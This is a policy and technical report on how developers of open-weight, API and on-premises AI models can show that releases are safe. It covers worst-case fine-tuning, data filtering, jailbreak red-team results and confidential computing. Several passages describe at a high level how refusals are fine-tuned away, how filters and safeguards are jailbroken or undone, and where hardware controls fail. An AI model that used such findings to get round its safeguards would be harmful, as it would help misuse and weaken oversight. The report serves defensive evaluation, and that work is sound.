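| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
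| Meta | February 2025 | Sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only the first three policies let a company relax its safeguards or security because of what others have done. The other three compare a model with existing tools to decide whether it is dangerous. This is less obvious but can have the same effect, because a rival's release raises the baseline and may keep a new model below the threshold.

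Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic committed to acknowledging the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to pressing the US government for regulation. OpenAI's conditions were stricter. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would then have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

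That last condition gives little protection when the other model is open-weight. Users can remove nearly all of an open-weight model's safeguards, so an API provider could drop most of its own and still be more protective.

These policies are changing. Meta's April 2026 revision keeps the "uniquely enable" test only for its top category. OpenAI's clause seems to have remained in force for most of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model. But Constantin (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, and the rewrite could remove or alter the clause.

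*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score for allowing marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know enough about a rival's model to use such a clause properly. The company would have to establish that the rival had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Closed rivals may keep some safeguards secret. An open-weight rival is easier to check because anyone can download the model and test it, but the effect on total risk remains difficult to establish.

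Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. That bases the minimum on good practice, whereas a clause that compares a model with rivals' models lets the least careful developer set it. The EU's AI Office also discourages such clauses, although the Code waives security duties for models weaker than a downloadable one.

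### Whether an equal download makes a release safe

The argument for these comparisons is that withholding a model adds little safety when people can already download an equally capable one. This is right for most kinds of misuse, provided that attackers know about the existing model and can run it just as easily. Releasing the new model then changes very little, and banning it would sacrifice the benefits of open weights for almost no gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that safety frameworks are most valuable for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

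The argument holds only if an equal model is already available. If open-weight developers will take five months to match a closed model, withholding its weights gives defenders that time. Anthropic's clause went further than the argument because it also covered a rival that was only about to cross the threshold.

Accumulation doesn't defeat the strict argument either, since a model that is truly equal adds no risk. Risk accumulates when developers treat a slightly better model as equal. Regulators should therefore look most closely at a release that would raise the baseline, because every later developer will be able to cite it. If past releases have already taken the total risk above the limit, blocking one more equal model won't lower it. Governments would have to reduce the risk in other ways, for example by strengthening defences or asking hosting platforms to remove the most dangerous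 models.

Ease of use is a bigger problem for the defence. Equally capable models can differ greatly in how many people can run them and how cheaply. AISI estimated that one full run of a simulated attack, at advertised prices, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would buy about 21 runs with the first and 840 with the second. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but a later model that combined its price with GLM-5.2's ability would add considerable risk, because expected harm rises with the number of attempts. A model that needed only a laptop would add risk for the same reason. Williams and colleagues also mention fame, since attackers may not know which model would help them most and may try a well-known one.

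Models that look equal may also differ in ways the tests miss. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack. A developer that had run only one of these tests would have chosen a comparison model that was not equal to GLM-5.2 on the other. Attackers can also combine models, using each for what it does best, so a new model may add risk even if it is no better overall than an existing one.

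The defence that similar models already exist is weakest for unintended harm. An attacker who already has one suitable model may not need another, but harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other models exist. The risk of losing control also grows with each new model. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and the first model's existence doesn't excuse the second developer's share of that risk.

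## Gathering evidence for an open-weight model

Whichever baseline a regulator chooses, an open-weight developer has to compare it with both the model it publishes and the models other people could make from its weights. The developer has to finish this work before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has had more than three million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but every existing copy would keep working.

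An API provider can treat the first weeks of use as part of its testing, but an open-weight developer needs all its evidence before release, and that evidence has to hold for as long as people use copies of the model. No developer can test against every future attacker, so it has to state which attackers its evidence covers and leave a safety margin for the rest. Tse and colleagues accept that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, and they want developers to report that uncertainty.

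### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and measures what the altered model can do. If even this version stays below the danger threshold, it matters much less whether attackers can remove the safeguards.

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and at least $1 million of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

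The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's general abilities were unharmed. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, to train one version for biology and another for cyber attacks. The biology version learned to use a web browser and practised finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill on which the model was furthest behind experts. The cyber version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

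The table shows how the fine-tuned versions compared with other models and with human experts.

| Compared with | Biology | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, a closed model | One point better on a test of practical know-how, worse on OpenAI's other tests, similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
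| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in protocols | No human scores |

The nonprofit SecureBio helped run the external biology tests, in which the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints from the testers. Cyber training barely helped, because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that the model's original training was already meant to correct.

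OpenAI's policy sets a "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The comparison with o3 supports this, since OpenAI had already placed o3 below the threshold. But the fine-tuned model cannot have been far below the threshold in biology, because OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

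The study supports its claim about marginal risk better than its claim about absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and made gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous by comparison, which is an error on the side of caution. However, they probably underestimated absolute risk. A real attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did, because the training sets were small, the software tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

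A safety margin has to cover this difference. If *c* is the altered model's best score, *T* is the danger threshold and *m* is the margin, the developer needs

c + m ≤ T

For an open-weight developer, the margin has to cover unlimited attempts and years of improvement in fine-tuning methods and software tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level cyber challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

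Few developers have published such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, and only gpt-oss reported one. Thinking Machines has since run a narrower version for Inkling. According to the paper, most researchers also test fine-tuning alone, although people can weaken safeguards in other ways, such as merging the model with another or compressing it. There is no standard set of alterations to test, so two developers could both report a "worst case" and mean very different things.

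### Filtering the training data

A worst-case test is persuasive only while the altered model remains fairly weak. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if AI capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. A developer whose model has the general ability to do serious harm needs a different argument, and the leading one is that the model never learned the dangerous subject.

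In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For others, the researchers used a keyword list to flag documents about hazardous biology, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

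The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biology relevant to biological threats, they scored no better than chance in the harder of two formats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

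The absolute cost is less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of relatively harmless test questions and documents on such subjects cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has measured this cost properly, but the attacker modelled in the gpt-oss study could easily afford it. Once one team has paid, it can give the altered model to everyone else.

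Filtering also does little when someone supplies the missing information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each one. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right document can also read it. The model adds danger mainly if it can find and combine material that the attacker couldn't. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without background knowledge might likewise do worse on a long, complicated task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers had not yet tested this directly in large models. A developer that relies on filtering should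 therefore give its model a search tool and test it on complete tasks.

Three studies from 2026 examined whether filtering works better or worse as models grow:

| Study | Models | Effect of filtering | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Language models, 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Stronger in larger models | Up to 13 times that of a leading method for removing knowledge after training |
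| Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* | Language models, 50 million to 5 billion parameters | Stronger in larger models | Tested only against about 0.5 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Stronger in larger models | About $80 or less of computing time restored performance |

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data. Their largest token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

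Roland and colleagues steered the sensitive data into separate modules that a developer can remove after training, rather than discarding it. The model without a module behaved much like one trained on filtered data. A developer that uses several release methods could therefore publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted customers through an API. But the fine-tuning test used only about 1/600 as much data as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

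Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. The effect varied widely between virus families, which the average results did not show. At the largest model size, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the lost performance on viral sequences, and on a separate task some other families showed almost no loss. A developer that reports only an average could miss a dangerous subject that its filter hardly affected.

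The agreement on how scale affects the amount the filter removes is encouraging, but the evidence on how hard the filter is to undo is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on their main measure. All these models are also very small by current standards. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

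The gpt-oss study contains discouraging evidence from a much larger model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that did not have this reduction. Halving the text on a subject is much weaker than removing it, so the result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*. It does show that a developer who claims to have filtered the training data also has to say what it removed and measure the model's remaining knowledge.

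Filtering seems to work for broad areas of science but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, and it may not work for narrow scientific topics. It is particularly awkward for cyber attack, because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering large datasets is expensive and error-prone and can reduce their quality.

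### Tamper-resistant training

Some developers and researchers try to build resistance into a model after its main training. They may train it so that harmful fine-tuning is less effective, or use "unlearning" methods that aim to remove knowledge it has acquired. If these methods worked reliably, an open-weight developer could keep a dangerous subject in the training data and still publish a safe model.

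Defences against fine-tuning have not held up so far. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps, with few exceptions, and those exceptions tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

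Users can also undo these safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the hazardous biology, but the protection from circuit breaking, a leading method applied after training, quickly disappeared. A hospital or law firm that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents might remove the protection without knowing it.

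A reviewer should give little weight to a durability result that comes only from the developer. The useful figure is the cost, including data, of the cheapest successful attack that an independent team can find. This figure can only fall as methods improve, so it is a temporary upper limit on what an attack would cost rather than a guarantee of durability.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Neither filtering nor tamper resistance offers much help yet against cyber attacks, and it has become much harder to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in this area. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further safety work. Z.AI missed a release date it had announced for the weights, then published them on 28 August.

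Z.AI hesitated because its own figures showed that GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2 at both finding and exploiting software flaws. The score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, and from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above two leading closed models on CyberGym but remained behind both at exploiting flaws.

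A staged release can show a developer what real users attempt, including uses that its own testers never considered, before it commits to publishing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of staged release in the documentation for any of the models it surveyed, including Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since it wrote its risk framework with Z.AI.

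How much Z.AI could learn depends on who used the model during those two weeks, and accounts differ. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, whereas *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use it. Trusted partners can test a model expertly but won't show how criminals would use it. A subscription service might reveal some criminal use, but criminals who know the weights are coming have good reason to wait for them.

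The safeguards are another difficulty. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights need not keep any of these safeguards, so low misuse during the staged period would be evidence about the protected service but not much about the downloaded model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the release method changes, which here means testing the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights.

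IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that it added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment before publication because of the model's cyber abilities. The statement gives no results. Z.AI's licence also requires a security review before any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion offers the model to others as a service. This requirement covers a few very large hosts and does not address private misuse.

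The delay is some evidence of safety, because it shows that Z.AI was willing to postpone a release. It would be stronger evidence if Z.AI had stated beforehand which findings would stop the release, then published what it found. A longer stage with hosted fine-tuning would also be more informative. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a developer would usually not want to restrict the training data in such a trial, because the aim is to see realistic misuse.

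### Which claims developers can support

The methods support some safety claims much better than others. The table gives a judgement on six claims that an open-weight developer might make.

| Claim | Support at present |
|---|---|
| "A stated type of attacker cannot raise this model above the danger threshold" | Good if the developer fine-tunes it seriously, outsiders check the tests and the score leaves a wide margin |
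| "This model adds little to what people can already download" | Good for a stated date and set of tests, if the developer examines all the models under similar conditions |
| "This model lacks a particular body of scientific knowledge" | Fair for small models; uncertain for the largest |
| "Restoring that knowledge would be expensive" | Weak on computing costs; unknown on the cost of data |
| "The model's refusals will survive fine-tuning" | Poor |
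| "We will detect and stop misuse after release" | Poor for copies on private machines |

The first claim is the most useful because it doesn't depend on any safeguard continuing to work, but developers won't be able to make it once their models improve enough. They can't simply make the third or fourth claim instead, because the evidence for those comes from much smaller models. Until someone tests filtering on models near the frontier, the developer of a highly capable model should keep the weights private or release a weaker version.

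A reviewer may struggle to check even a sound claim about filtering, since the weights don't contain a list of the documents used in training. Cryptographers are developing ways to prove that a developer excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but these need far too much computing power for a large model. For now, the developer has to give the reviewer access to the data and the filter, or let the reviewer test the finished model for the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. Testing the model gives better evidence of safety, because a model might learn something dangerous from documents that each look harmless.

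Tools for tracing models after release offer limited help with the last claim. Researchers can sometimes work out which published model an altered copy came from, or build an identifying mark into the weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning can erase many of these marks. Tracing can help investigators after an attack and show developers how people adapt their models, but it can't stop anyone from using a copy.

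### When inspection and defensive use lower the risk

Open-weight developers often argue that publishing a model's weights improves safety because outsiders can inspect the model and defenders can use it to protect their own systems. Both benefits are real, but a reviewer should count them as evidence of lower risk only in certain circumstances.

Inspection helps most before release. Independent teams with full access to the weights can try the same alterations as an attacker, and the developer can still act on their findings. After release, many more people can look for faults, and they can use realistic attack tools that an API provider might block. But a fix protects only those who install it, and an attacker will keep the old version, so later inspection reduces accidents more than deliberate misuse. It can also make future models safer, including those from other companies. That is a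 good reason to value openness, but it is not evidence about this release.

The possibility of inspection is even weaker evidence. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of scrutiny depend on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. A developer could fairly cite completed audits, the faults they found and the proportion of those faults that users have fixed, but it shouldn't get credit for audits it hopes someone will do.

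Defensive use of a model can directly reduce risk. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. A vulnerability stops being useful to attackers only after maintainers have repaired it and users have installed the update. The relevant evidence is therefore how many of the serious ones were fixed before the weights became public, and whether defenders can keep repairing vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them.

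The developer also has to show that defenders needed the weights. While GLM-5.3's weights were still private, Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code, so defenders could get much of the benefit without publication. The weights add protection for organisations that can't send confidential code to an outside company, or whose work a closed provider blocks, as happened to Hugging Face when its systems were attacked. A developer could estimate this extra protection by asking such organisations what they would use instead. If a vetted API or an on-premises copy would serve them equally well, their defensive work is a reason to give them access, but it doesn't offset the risk of publishing the weights.

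## Gathering evidence for API and on-premises models

A vetted API or an on-premises copy is safer than published weights only if its controls work. An open-weight developer has to show how dangerous its model is without safeguards. An API provider can also rely on filters, account checks and fixes, so it has to show how often these fail and how quickly it detects the failures. API providers now publish a fair amount of this evidence, but most of what on-premises suppliers publish is contracts.

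### What filters miss and what they wrongly block

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions with identical weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those filters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cyber filter for Fable 5.1. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filter fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber attacks than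 Opus 4.8 does.

That conclusion holds only for requests the filter catches. A provider therefore has to measure both the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless requests that get blocked. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests to catch more harmful ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5, the previous version, than for earlier models.

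Harmful requests are rare, so even a small rate of wrong blocks matters. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter misclassifies 1% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests but also blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of what it blocks is harmless. Staff reviewing blocked conversations would have trouble finding the real attackers.

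Fable 5.1's filters reached the ceiling of Anthropic's own test for catching harmful cyber requests. This is a good result, but a test that a filter passes completely can't show how often it will miss new kinds of request. On wrongly blocked requests, the public figures are mostly indirect:

- At least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions ran without triggering the switch to another model, according to SecurityWeek.
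- An August update cut such switches on biology questions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
- Users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Fewer interventions don't prove that a filter has become more accurate, since a filter that missed more attacks would also intervene less. Cyber interventions fell partly because Anthropic now lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A provider should report the rates of both missed attacks and mistaken interventions for the same version of its filter, using the same definition of harm.

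Wrong blocks can reduce safety as well as convenience, as when closed models refused to process Hugging Face's forensic data during an attack.

### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

Attackers change their approach when a filter blocks them, so providers also hire people to attack the whole system and record how much effort they put in. The table gives results for Fable 5, from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, and for Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's system card. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many tasks.

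| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked only on particular tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% of attacks succeeded, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a weaker model |
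| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |

Anthropic later revised the automated test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. A separate automated attacker from the company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in small code samples and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them.

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. For 6,700 prompts, that upper limit is about 0.045%, or one in 2,200. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their success rate could be higher.

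In the four Trajectory Labs sessions that produced an exploit, the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own.

Fable 5's launch shows why providers also need a way to grade failures. Days after the model came out, the US government restricted it under an export-control order. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the government acted over a jailbreak that made the model point out vulnerabilities in code and, once, show how an attacker might exploit one. Earlier tests had not ruled out such a jailbreak, and people disagreed about how serious this one was.

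Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. Because this baseline moves as other models improve, the same jailbreak can later receive a lower score. A provider that uses the scale should keep the raw results so that a reviewer can also compare them with the tools available on a fixed date.

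Results from the UK's AISI are more independent and less comforting. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI defeated the safeguards of every leading model it tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which matches the "roughly 40-fold" improvement in the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

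Protection also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a provider's results in biology can't show that the rest of its service is safe. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money each company put into its defences. One company's results are therefore weak evidence of how well another company's models are protected.

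Seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. These figures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A provider should date its results and repeat the tests. It also needs other controls that can catch an attacker during those seven hours.

### Account enforcement, vetting and repair

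Account enforcement helps by limiting the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability p of success and the provider closes the account after k attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one in 2,200, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success with 20 attempts and about a 99% chance with 10,000. The same filter can therefore be adequate or nearly useless, depending on how soon the provider acts.

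The calculation assumes that the attacker can't open another account. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models' abilities use thousands of fake accounts, so a provider has to count attempts per attacker as well as per account. It should measure the time from the first harmful request to suspension, the number of harmful answers given in between, and the share of banned users who return. Outsiders can test this by opening ordinary accounts and attempting misuse without warning the enforcement team.

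Company policies tend to name these controls without measuring them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared safety policies in force in 2025 and found that OpenAI used account-level enforcement and real-time monitoring for GPT-5. It described Anthropic's deployment and security measures as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols.

Vetting customers before they get access reduces the number of attackers who can attempt misuse. Anthropic runs separate vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and at launch it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. To show that vetting works, a provider could have testers apply with false credentials, then report how many were accepted and how many legitimate applicants it rejected. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts expected harm about 200-fold, and results from tests like these could replace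 that assumption.

Providers know much less about their ordinary users. The export-control order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

The suspension was also an unplanned test of how quickly a provider can withdraw models. The newsletter aicentral reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that requests to both models were failing by 9:59 pm. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department's AI lab had tested a new filter. The nearly three-week suspension isn't a good measure of repair time, because it included what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a standoff between the company and the government.

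Fast withdrawal is of limited use if the provider is slow to notice a problem. If a flaw lets through r harmful answers a day, and the provider takes D days to detect it and R days to repair it, the total is

r × (D + R)

If a flaw gives attackers 10 harmful answers a day, and the provider takes five days to detect it and two more to repair it, attackers get 70 answers. If the provider instead withdraws the model within five hours of detection, attackers still get about 52. Providers can't take back answers that attackers already have, so they should report detection times separately.

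Privacy agreements can slow detection further. Some business customers use Fable 5.1 under terms that stop Anthropic from keeping their data, so Anthropic has less to examine for slow or scattered misuse. Anthropic plans to store such data in infrastructure the customer controls and, by default, to leave any human review to the customer. API customers would then take on some of the duties that on-premises customers already have.

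### Who controls an on-premises model

How much control an on-premises supplier has depends mainly on whether it can reach the site. The table has separate entries for connected sites, isolated sites and protected hardware, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the machine. Protected hardware can be used at either kind of site.

| Control | Connected site | Isolated site | Protected hardware |
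|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Customer; supplier sees only what the customer agrees to send | Customer, or supplier's staff if they run the system | Customer; supplier can check the software without reading prompts |
| Updating | Supplier, over the connection | Whoever operates the site | Supplier approves each version; the operator installs it |
| Revoking access | Supplier can stop the model remotely | Someone has to act on site | Supplier can withhold the decryption key at the next check |

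Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises but needs a constant internet connection. The customer buys and maintains the hardware, and Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A Google technician installs the system, which then sends Google a regular signal to confirm that nobody has altered the software. If the signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the model shuts down until the signal resumes (Google Cloud, *How it works*).

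Google could presumably stop a customer's model by refusing to accept the signal, which gives it a strong means of revocation. But the signal shows only that the right software is running. Google markets the product as a way for customers to keep all their data on site, so Google would not see an employee asking the model for help with an attack. The documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its modest abilities currently limit the risk more than any monitoring does.

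**Isolated sites.** Google also supplies sites with no outside connection. When Gemini became generally available for them in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers received audit logs and tools for detecting harmful content. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers can use the generative models only as a service that Google operates, and may not download any part of them. Google's operators can therefore update or stop a model even though it is not reachable over the internet. Customers who operate other Google software themselves have 30 days to install each new release, during which a known flaw can remain unfixed.

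Cohere, a Canadian company that specialises in business customers, keeps much less control. In *Private deployments*, it promises that it has "zero access" to the data its customers process, including at isolated sites. Customers can also fine-tune the model privately (*Private deployment overview*), so Cohere can't know whether the model at a customer's site still behaves like the one it tested.

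### What confidential computing protects

The technology behind protected hardware is confidential computing, in which a processor runs software in sealed memory that even the machine's administrators can't read. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, by the company that makes most advanced AI chips, describes how a supplier can use it to protect a private model:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and lists the exact software that may use them.
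2. The customer's machine starts the software in sealed memory, and the hardware produces evidence of what is running. This step is called attestation.
3. A key-release authority compares the evidence with the supplier's list.
4. If they match, it releases the key, and the weights become readable only inside the sealed memory and the protected graphics processors.

This can protect safeguards as well as weights. If the approved software includes an output filter, a customer that removes the filter changes the evidence and doesn't get the key. A supplier could then show that every running copy still has its filter, which an open-weight developer can't do. The supplier would have to exclude private fine-tuning from the approved software or approve each altered model separately.

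Confidential computing doesn't stop an authorised user from sending harmful requests to the sealed model. Under NVIDIA's division of duties, the customer controls the logs and the supplier doesn't see them, so the supplier knows that the filter is running but not how often it fails.

Revocation depends on how often the machine has to pass a check. A check at start-up stops a withdrawn model only when someone restarts it, whereas Google's regular signal can stop one that is already running. An isolated site has to host the key-release authority itself. If the customer's administrators run it, they could release the key to unapproved software. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the technology doesn't address.

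NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks of information through signals such as timing or power use. These exclusions matter much more on a customer's premises than in a supplier's data centre, because the customer can open the machine. Confidential computing is therefore good evidence that a model is protected from a curious administrator, but weak evidence that it is protected from a customer or intruder with time and laboratory equipment. A supplier that relies on it should have independent experts attack the actual machine, with physical access, and report what the attack cost.

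### Using contracts and vetting in place of monitoring

An on-premises customer can sometimes monitor users better than an API provider can. A bank, for example, knows its staff by name, controls their computers and can dismiss or prosecute them. A supplier can rely on the customer's monitoring in place of its own if it vets the customer, requires it to keep the filters on and retain logs, and checks that it does. The supplier then has to show that the customer's monitoring works.

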